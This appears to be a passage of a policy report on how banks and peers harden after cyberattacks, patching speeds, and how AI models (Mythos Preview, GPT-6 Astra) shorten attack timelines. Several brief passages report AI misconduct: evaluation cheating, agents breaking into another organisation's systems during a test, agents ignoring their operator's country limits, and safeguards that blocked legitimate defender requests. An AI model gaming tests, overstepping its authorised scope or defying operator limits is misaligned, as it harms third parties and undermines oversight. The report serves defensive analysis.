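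This may also explain why the banks Kim and Miner studied learned so much from near-failures. A bank that almost collapses usually loses money and frightens its depositors, so its competitors can see how close it came. A failed cyberattack may leave no such signs. Tien Phong Bank, for instance, kept quiet about the theft it stopped in late 2015. The bank may have seen stopping the theft as a success, but news of the attempt could have warned Bangladesh Bank about two months before its own loss.

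Near misses don't always reassure people about cybersecurity. In one of the experiments in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, participants with a near miss in mind chose safer responses significantly more often when the researchers described the options in terms of gains. The reassuring effect of near misses seen with hurricanes and space missions may therefore be weaker in cybersecurity, or even reverse. These experiments also test individuals, whereas committees usually decide how a bank responds. In *Close encounters*, Dillon leaves for future research the question of which view would win if near misses reassured some members of a group and alarmed others.

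### How soon the changes come

Some victims begin making changes within months. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier version of the study of job advertisements, found that demand for cybersecurity workers rose in the quarters after a breach. Many of the new jobs were in managing and developing security strategy, so the new staff would take longer still to change any systems. The ransomware study can only date the added protection to some point in the one to four years after each attack.

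The timing is even less precise for peers. Wu used annual reports, which companies publish about 364 days apart, so if a competitor is breached just after one report, a company's response can't appear until the next, almost a year later. Ashraf's measure also comes from periodic company reports. Attackers reused the method from the Ronin theft within about three months and the method from the Bangladesh theft in less than six. A peer could have been robbed before its next annual report, and these studies would still count it as a success if it had strengthened its controls by then.

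The studies therefore support the idea that an attack has a modest warning effect, with some of the victim's peers improving over a year or more, usually by less than the victim. They can't show whether half of the exposed peers fixed a particular weakness before attackers targeted it again. Measuring that would require repeated checks of the same systems. For flaws in internet-facing software, such checks can reveal within days who has installed a patch.

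## How quickly are publicly known software flaws fixed?

Organisations with good tools now take two or three weeks to fix half of the machines affected by a flaw that attackers are known to use. Among all organisations with systems on the internet, fixing half takes months, and some machines stay vulnerable for years. Attackers often start using a flaw within days of its announcement, or before it.

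### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The US National Security Agency had built an exploit for the flaw, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April. Two worms then used the exploit. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya on 27 June, 46 days after WannaCry. Together they form a natural experiment on whether a frightening attack makes other organisations install an available patch.

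The WannaCry worm locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the health service's IT body had told trusts in March and again in April to install the patch for the flaw the worm used. Nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. The worm could have done more harm, but it contained an accidental kill switch. It shut down if a certain web address existed, so a researcher halted it within hours by registering the address.

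Six weeks later, in the week before NotPetya, the antivirus company Avast found 38 million PCs still unpatched against the same exploit. Avast did not publish the number that had been patched, so it is unclear whether more than half of the exposed machines were safe by then. Patching may have been quick enough to pass the test for fast hardening, yet NotPetya was probably the costliest cyberattack up to that time. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion.

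Patching alone would not have stopped NotPetya. Its makers first broke into the company behind a popular Ukrainian accounting program and sent the worm to customers as a routine update. The victims included more than 20 Ukrainian banks. Inside a network, the worm used the leaked exploit, but it also collected passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines. If an administrator had recently logged in to one infected computer, the worm could use that password on thousands of fully patched ones. To contain the worm, a firm had to patch its computers, limit what each password gave access to, and divide its network into sections.

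Some of NotPetya's victims had probably patched after WannaCry and lost their computers anyway, so the attack is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than the dates suggest. A clearer failure came in August 2018, when a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC almost 17 months after the patch was released.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt traffic. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which might include passwords or the secret key that protected all its traffic. The flaw was announced on 7 April 2014, along with a patch, and researchers led by Zakir Durumeric saw the first attempts to exploit it within a day. They estimated that 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at the start. The share was about 11% when they began scanning two days after the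 announcement, and about 3% after almost two months.

The exposed share therefore halved at least once in the first two days, but then took about a month on average to halve again. Patched sites also needed to replace their security certificates, because a thief who already had the secret key could go on using it. Only about one in ten of the popular sites that were still vulnerable in the first scan did so within the next month.

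The same researchers also tested whether a personal warning helps. About three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, they emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half of the servers that were still vulnerable. Eight days later, 39.5% of the warned group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the others. Most of the warned group still had not patched, but the emails raised the patching rate by almost half even though Heartbleed had already been in the news for weeks.

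Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, took much longer to fix. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of events. An attacker could send a program a line of text that made it download and run the attacker's code when Log4j recorded the line. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often as a component of other components, so many firms had to find out which of their products contained it and then wait for each maker's update.

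The security company Tenable found the Log4Shell flaw on about 10% of the machines it checked in December 2021 and on 2.5% the following October, so the share halved roughly every five months. In October 2022, 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. In many cases the flaw had come back after a complete repair, for example when someone installed old software on a new server. Yet a US government review in July 2022 found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

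### Flaws that attackers already use

The best current data cover flaws on a public list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports that CISA lists a flaw only if a remedy exists and the agency has evidence that attackers have tried to exploit the flaw.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) uses more than a billion repair records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record covers one flaw from CISA's list on one machine. The table shows the share of these records still open after CISA listed the flaw.

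| Days since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Interpolating between the first two rows gives a half-life of about 12 days in 2024 and 17 days in 2025. Repair became faster for two years and then slowed. Qualys attributes the slowdown to volume, since the number of records grew by 78% in the last year while the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days. But that median excludes unfixed flaws, so it can stay the same while the number of unpatched machines grows. Qualys also sells the remedy it recommends, automated patching. The workload is growing, though. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, count about ten newly published critical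 flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day since April 2026, a jump that may be partly due to AI.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows the same decline. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that these figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. They look far worse than Qualys' figures, probably because the two companies count repairs differently. If a bank has a flaw on 100 servers and patches 95, Qualys records 95 repairs and five open flaws, while Verizon still counts the flaw as open. Verizon's measure is more relevant to the bank if any of the five unpatched servers leads to the payment system.

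Neither publishes a repair curve for finance. The best figures for finance alone are older and come from Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' systems across the internet from outside. In its data for 2023, organisations of all kinds took 175 days to fix half of their listed flaws and 621 days to fix half of their other flaws. Edwards, in *Examining CISA KEV Performance in the Financial Sector*, found that financial firms took about four months to fix half of their listed flaws, 55 days less than the global figure. Capital markets firms, such as brokers and exchanges, took 45 days, but they were more likely than other financial firms to have a listed flaw.

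These half-lives are much longer than Qualys' because Bitsight covers more than a million organisations, many of which have no system for tracking flaws, whereas Qualys' customers pay for one. Bitsight can also see only about a fifth of the listed flaws, all on machines reachable from the internet. Within that fifth, finance had unusually many flaws in gateways, the devices through which staff and partners connect from outside, which can leave a bank exposed even if its website is well maintained.

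### What deadlines achieved for US agencies

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws by a set date, and it has repeatedly shortened the time allowed. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that in 2015 agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix critical flaws. CISA gave them 30 days that year and cut this to 15 in 2019. In November 2021 it started the list of exploited flaws and ordered agencies to fix each one by its own deadline, most often two or three weeks after listing.

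The order seems to have worked, at least in part. SecurityWeek reported that by 2023 the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which the order did not bind. Edwards' 2024 report, which used data from outside the government, also suggests the order helped. Organisations in general met CISA's deadlines for only 40% of listed flaws, and agencies bound by the order were 63% more likely to meet them. If the 63% is relative to that 40%, agencies fixed about 65% on time.

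The deadline can't fully explain how agencies responded, because CISA also monitored them. An official told Congress that CISA could see flaws at 102 agencies in real time, The Record reported. Agencies that know they are being monitored may act even without a penalty, and the 2021 order had none. The order also failed in some cases. It set a seven-day deadline for a flaw in Cisco security devices that spies were exploiting in 2024, but the government sector took an average of 116 days, according to Tenable.

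In June 2026 CISA replaced the order with a stricter one, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack (CISA, 2026). The new order sets a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, such as a listed flaw on an internet-facing machine if attackers can automate the exploit (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). The deadline for less urgent flaws is 14 or 60 days. Agencies had 180 days to prepare (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*), which puts the start at 7 December 2026. From the same date, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires suppliers to follow matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026). Those suppliers also serve private customers, so some banks may benefit even though the order does not apply to them.

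### How soon attackers start

Google's 2025 average, which puts exploitation seven days before the patch, is easy to misread. It leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and a few very early attacks can pull it below zero. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, a second 4 days after and a third 15 days after, the average is −7 days, but a bank that installs each patch within three days of its release still fixes two of the three flaws before attackers exploit them.

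Other measures suggest that such cases are common. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day the flaw's public record appeared (cited in SafeBreach, 2026). Defenders had at least some warning of the other 71%. Even some of the 29% may have had a patch before the record appeared, because the record can appear weeks after the software maker's announcement. For example, a flaw in Google's Chrome browser was disclosed on 28 October 2021, but its formal record was not published until 23 November (Edwards).

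Qualys studied 52 prominent flaws. Attackers had exploited 26 of them before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the 52, the average organisation took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Qualys chose flaws with a well-documented history of attacks, so the sample probably over-represents the most serious cases.

Attackers may not have sped up as much as Google's series implies. In 2021 CISA reported that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. VulnCheck's figure for 2025 is lower, at 29%. The two lists differ, so this does not mean that attackers slowed down, but very early exploitation is clearly not new.

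Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days to 5, though this depends on how fast CISA responds as well as how fast attackers do. The 146 flaws were only 0.8% of the serious flaws disclosed that year, so a bank that could tell which ones mattered would have to hurry to fix only a small fraction.

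### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that organisations fix half of the exposed systems every *h* days. After *T* days, the share still exposed is

2^(−*T*/*h*).

If half of the remaining exposed systems are fixed every 30 days (a half-life of 30 days), about 35% are still exposed after 45 days, roughly the gap between WannaCry and NotPetya. If attackers return after only 5 days, 89% are still exposed. Bitsight found a half-life of four months for finance, which would leave about 77% exposed after 45 days.

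If ten institutions each have a 35% chance of being exposed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 99% (1 − 0.65¹⁰). Halving the half-life to 15 days cuts each institution's chance to 12.5%, but the chance that at least one is exposed is still 74%. With the original half-life of 30 days, it would take almost four months for the chance that all ten are safe to reach 50%.

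Real repair does not keep a constant pace, however. Qualys' 2025 figures imply a different half-life for each period.

| Days since listing | Share open at start | Share open at end | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 28 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 28 to 91 | 35.0% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 91 to 182 | 20.6% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 182 to 364 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 317 days |

Organisations fix the easy machines first. The rest may have no clear owner, run software too old to update, or do work that the firm is reluctant to interrupt. Banks have particular reason to be cautious, because a hasty patch can cause an outage. If firms kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 17 days, about 2% would still be open after 91 days. Qualys measured about ten times that share in 2025.

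The model also treats every system as equally important. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) shows that the products with the highest share of unfixed machines are tools for software development, followed by programs that run many virtual computers on one machine and programs for managing computers remotely. An attacker who takes over one of these may be able to control many other machines, including patched ones, so the model can understate the danger. In other firms it overstates the danger. If a bank patches its internet-facing servers on the first day and leaves a hundred isolated machines for later, most of its systems are still unpatched, but an attacker may be unable to reach any of them. Qualys found in its own tests that only a fraction of the flaws rated highly exploitable were a real risk once other defences were taken into account.

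Banks that share a supplier are not exposed independently. Suppose that all ten banks depend on one supplier, which has a 35% chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one bank is exposed falls from 99% to 35%, but if the supplier is exposed, all ten banks are exposed at once. On average, 3.5 banks are exposed in both cases. For the financial system as a whole, a 35% chance that all ten are exposed may well be worse than the near-certainty that a few are. Verizon found that suppliers or other outside parties played a part in 34% of breaches at financial firms. Their weaknesses can also last longer than software flaws. In third parties' cloud accounts, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions that Verizon's data recorded.

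The model understates exposure when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, because it starts counting too late. Qualys gives the example of a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program. Exploits were circulating 110 days before the flaw was disclosed in 2023, and organisations then took an average of 137 days to fix it. Faster patching could have shortened only those 137 days of the 247-day exposure. Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so for some of the most serious flaws, CISA's 2026 order requires agencies to check for break-ins that happened before they installed the patch.

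## How does AI change the time defenders have?

After most earlier attacks, peer firms had at least some time before attackers used the method again, because skilled people had to find the next flaw, write the exploit and work through each victim's network. AI models can now do much of this work in hours and at low cost. They also help software makers find and fix flaws sooner, but installing each fix on the machines that need it is still slow.

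### What current models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. In these tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. The Decoder reported that in a later comparison GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

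AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and has to find flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it controls the network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

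The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
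| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

AI first took over a weakly defended network less than eight months before it succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on a better secured one. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

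Models have also improved at attacking real products. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges using current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database program that would let an attacker run commands on the server. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

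OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is more alarming. It reports that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two companies may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Their disagreement matters less for banks than it might seem, because the Bank of England's testers still get into large firms through weak passwords and missing patches.

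### What a simulated attack leaves out

AISI's earlier ranges begin after an intruder has got into the network. Nobody defends them, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Zero Energy's stronger security addresses part of this limitation, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching there either and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.

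The lack of defenders in cyber ranges matters because SWIFT found that banks caught most intruders while they were still exploring. A range exercise also ends once the model controls the network, but a bank thief must still get the money out, and most of the Bangladesh attempt failed at that stage.

Test scores can overstate or understate an AI model's hacking skill. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a patient attacker might do better. There is also some evidence from real systems. In 2026 AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, compromised another organisation's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

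### What an attempt costs

AI companies charge by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At July 2026 prices, they estimate that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap models such as DeepSeek. The ranges reflect different mixes of tokens, since the text a model writes costs more than the text it reads.

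These prices are per attempt, and an attempt may fail. Mythos Preview first took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so at the BIS prices each success would have cost about $17,000 to $33,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the cheap models, got less far on the same range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that had never completed it. So in mid-2026, an attempt at the lowest price would probably have failed even in an undefended network.

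However, the BIS may have overestimated the price of the tokens. AISI's own runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, while the BIS figures imply $1,000 to $2,000 for the same number of tokens with a later Opus model. The difference is probably because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and AI companies usually charge less for repeated text.

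By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest takeover of Zero Energy had cost an estimated $50. At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 institutions for $50,000, less than a thousandth of what thieves took from Bangladesh Bank. A real bank's network is much larger than a cyber range and would cost more to attack, but computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone who hopes to steal millions.

### What changes for the victim's peers

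The reuse time can shrink to hours or less. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that one person began on 31 August 2026 with a few hundred AI agents. The agents targeted two flaws in print-management software used by schools and offices. The flaws had been public for four days. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits and broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

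Even the period before a patch is becoming less safe. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix. Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* whose AI agents found an exploit well before the public patch, working from little more than a rough idea of the flaw. In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use, leaked early. Ezra and Zhang write that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix.

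AI also makes it easier to attack many institutions at once. If attackers hit every exposed institution on the same day, the others have no time to learn from the first victim. *T* in the exposure formula 2^(−*T*/*h*) is then close to zero, so nearly all of them are still exposed, however short the half-life *h* is. Clop did something similar with MOVEit, apparently without AI, but it mostly copied files from the servers it reached. Exploring hundreds of internal networks at the same time would have required hundreds of skilled intruders, whom AI agents could replace.

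Finally, skilled methods are reaching more people. The agents in the printing campaign ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Its maker can't monitor private use or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its April skills between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US models.

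Access to a skilled model doesn't make the user competent. In May 2026 Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but that their own errors probably interfered. The agents in the printing campaign ignored a list of 28 countries that their operator had told them to avoid.

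### How AI helps defenders

Aldasoro and colleagues explain that hacking suits AI well because each step of an attack returns a result, such as an error message or a log entry, that shows whether the step worked. Defenders who search for flaws in their own systems get the same quick feedback.

The clearest sign of a benefit is in Firefox, where monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Nobody knows yet whether the higher rate will last. A drop would be good news if it happened because few flaws were left to find.

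AI can also review code and settings that few people have time to check. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several of the most capable models to check a test version of their own research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real mistakes. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams scanned the UK government's public code. The UK Government warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to finding and fixing real flaws.

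A review can find flaws but can't show that none remain, whereas a machine-checked proof can rule out some kinds of flaw. An engineer states a property precisely, for example that no input can make a program read memory outside the area set aside for it. Heartbleed allowed such a read. A small checking program then verifies every step of a proof that the property holds. Such proofs have traditionally taken specialists years, even for fairly small programs, but the work suits AI because the checker rejects a wrong step at once and the model can try again. The proof guarantees only the stated property, so it would not have stopped the Bangladesh theft, in which the thieves used stolen passwords.

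AI companies can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This also reduced a side effect of the safeguards, which had been blocking many legitimate requests from defenders. OpenAI at first limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The safeguards on the general version are stronger than before but incomplete. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with an attack, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch some of the rest.

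Defenders' head starts may not last long. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the promised advantage was disappearing faster than expected.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it everywhere

Most copies of Firefox update themselves, so a fix reaches users within days. Patches for a bank's payment systems need testing first and take much longer. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Installation alone could use up most of a four-month head start, and somebody has to find the flaw and write the patch first.

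Faster discovery of vulnerabilities can make a slow institution less safe for a while. Suppose a bank receives ten patches a week and takes an average of 12 weeks to install each one, so about 120 are waiting at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches and installation takes as long as before, about 240 will be waiting. To keep the backlog at 120, the bank would have to cut the average installation time to six weeks.

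Delaying a patch is also more dangerous than it used to be. A published patch shows attackers what the maker changed, and therefore where the flaw is. According to Ezra and Zhang, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, warns that AI makes it easier to turn this information into an exploit. AI could speed up the bank's testing too, but the bank would still have to wait until it can interrupt payments to install the patch.

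### Who gains more?

The BIS economists argue that costs may favour attackers. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in, so a tool that makes ways in cheaper to find can help attackers more even if both sides adopt it equally fast. The IMF note by Adrian and colleagues takes a similar view of the costs. If a bank has 1,000 systems and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a way into each, the attacker is almost certain to get in somewhere. If the bank halves that chance to 0.5%, the attacker still succeeds more than 99% of the time. The bank would have to reduce the chance for each system to just under 0.07% to have an even chance of keeping the attacker out.

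Aldasoro and colleagues also say that firms may search shared software for flaws less than would be best for the financial system, because a firm that finds a flaw pays for the search while other users get much of the benefit. This is an argument for authorities and banks to organise the scanning together.

Once an intruder is inside, though, the odds can favour the defender. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the intruder has a 60% chance of staying hidden throughout. If good monitoring cuts the chance per step to 80%, the chance of staying hidden throughout falls to 11%. Irregular's results suggest that models still often fail to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run of the tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of the tests of evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Detection only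 helps if someone acts in time, and a five-hour attack could be over before the security staff arrive in the morning.

Defenders also have the advantage of seeing the code first, since developers can search a program for flaws before release and attackers usually have to wait. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Google Cloud executive deSouza expects AI review to become part of software development, eventually making code harder to exploit than ever. But deSouza also expects a dangerous transition in which attackers use AI to find flaws in existing software while defenders are still repairing it. The BIS argument is strongest during that transition, so both views can be right. The transition will probably last longest at institutions with old systems that are hard to replace, including many banks.

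Investors' reactions do little to settle the question. Shares in several cybersecurity firms fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, although a greater threat of cyberattacks should increase demand for their products. Many observers thought investors expected AI to make existing products obsolete, but the BIS economists point out that investors may instead have expected AI to improve firms' in-house defences.

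### AI-enabled worms and the size of past losses

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tried to estimate how much AI would increase the danger from data-destroying worms such as NotPetya. They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, which works against widely used software, spreads without anyone opening a file and lets the attacker run code with high privileges. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya did not have to develop one because they could use one that had leaked from the NSA. Many people might be willing to use another. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security then left major attacks mostly to states.

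In a survey that began in 2025, before Mythos, Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters per round to compare two scenarios. In one, AI made no further progress. In the other, a model that anyone could download without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was about three times as high in the second scenario. Expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model covers only the first major worm and puts the increase in expected damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

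The respondents generally thought that giving vetted defenders a four-month head start would reduce the risk, but several doubted that this would be long enough. The figures are rough because the sample was small, and they apply only if AI reaches the assumed level. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They did not think the condition had been met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

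Even the larger figures are small relative to the economy. NotPetya's $10 billion was about 0.01% of world output in 2017, and the $100 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimate for a worst-case version would have been about 0.1%. This is a good reason to be sceptical of predictions that AI-enabled hacking will soon cause an economic collapse. Attackers have had powerful exploits before, and most victims restored their systems within weeks. But elite exploits were scarce then, and few attacks hit many large institutions at once. Average losses are also a poor guide to the damage from a failure at a payment system that every bank depends on. Modest losses also help explain why so many firms put off repairs, since waiting has cost most of them very little in most years.

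## What did banks and supervisors do after the Claude Mythos announcement?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, nobody had used the model to steal from a bank. Banks and supervisors knew what it could do in tests and had to decide how much to change before a serious attack. By early December, Bank of America had assigned about 4,000 people to repairs, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, was reviewing their plans. But no authority had published figures showing that banks had become harder to break into.

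The episode tests whether a demonstration alone can make a sector harden. The evidence is clearest up to the end of August, when one person's AI agents began breaking into hundreds of organisations through print-management software. By October banks were also reacting to AI-assisted attacks on banks in South Korea, so what they did from then on can't be attributed to Mythos alone. Officials were also aware of the danger before April. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, had encouraged governments to monitor AI's effects on cybersecurity and address the risks early.

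### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The named launch partners were mostly technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain widely used software also got access.

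A bank can benefit from the scheme without taking part. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, the fix reaches every bank through ordinary updates. Flaws in a bank's own programs are harder to deal with, because searching for them this way requires access to both the code and a capable model, and in April very few banks had both.

Most early finds were in shared software. Adrian and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and another in the video program FFmpeg was 16 years old and had gone undetected through more than a million automated test runs. There are no comparable public figures for flaws in banks' own systems. Adrian and colleagues expect AI to find flaws in old programs written in languages few human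 attackers know, which should worry banks, but they also note that AI is less effective against custom-built systems.

OpenAI soon started a similar scheme, Daybreak, for GPT-5.5. The law firm Linklaters (2026) warns that one round of searching may not be enough, because each new model may find flaws that the previous one missed. It cites an AISI estimate that AI's hacking ability was doubling as fast as every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would have almost tripled between the Mythos announcement and 31 October, when banks supervised by the ECB had to submit their plans. A bank that searched all its code with Mythos Preview in May might have had to search it again in the autumn.

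### Warnings, questions and one deadline

Authorities reacted within weeks, but mostly with warnings and questions.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Central banks | Questioned banks about Mythos | Asked |
| May | UK Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority and Bank of England | Told firms to plan for AI-enabled attacks | Warned, under existing rules |
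| June | IMF staff | Proposed seven policy actions | Advised |
| 7 July | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Declared advanced AI models a source of systemic risk | Warned |
| 7 July | ECB | Told large banks to submit action plans by 31 October | Required a plan |
| September | Chair of the Financial Stability Board | Urged firms to prepare for more flaws and faster patching | Warned |
| October | Federal Reserve and two other US regulators | Questioned banks about their use of AI | Asked |
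| October | Bank of England and ECB | Pressed banks to improve their recovery plans | Asked |

Three bodies that do not supervise banks also acted. The G7 countries made a commitment in May, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued a statement in June, and the Bank for International Settlements published a policy survey in September.

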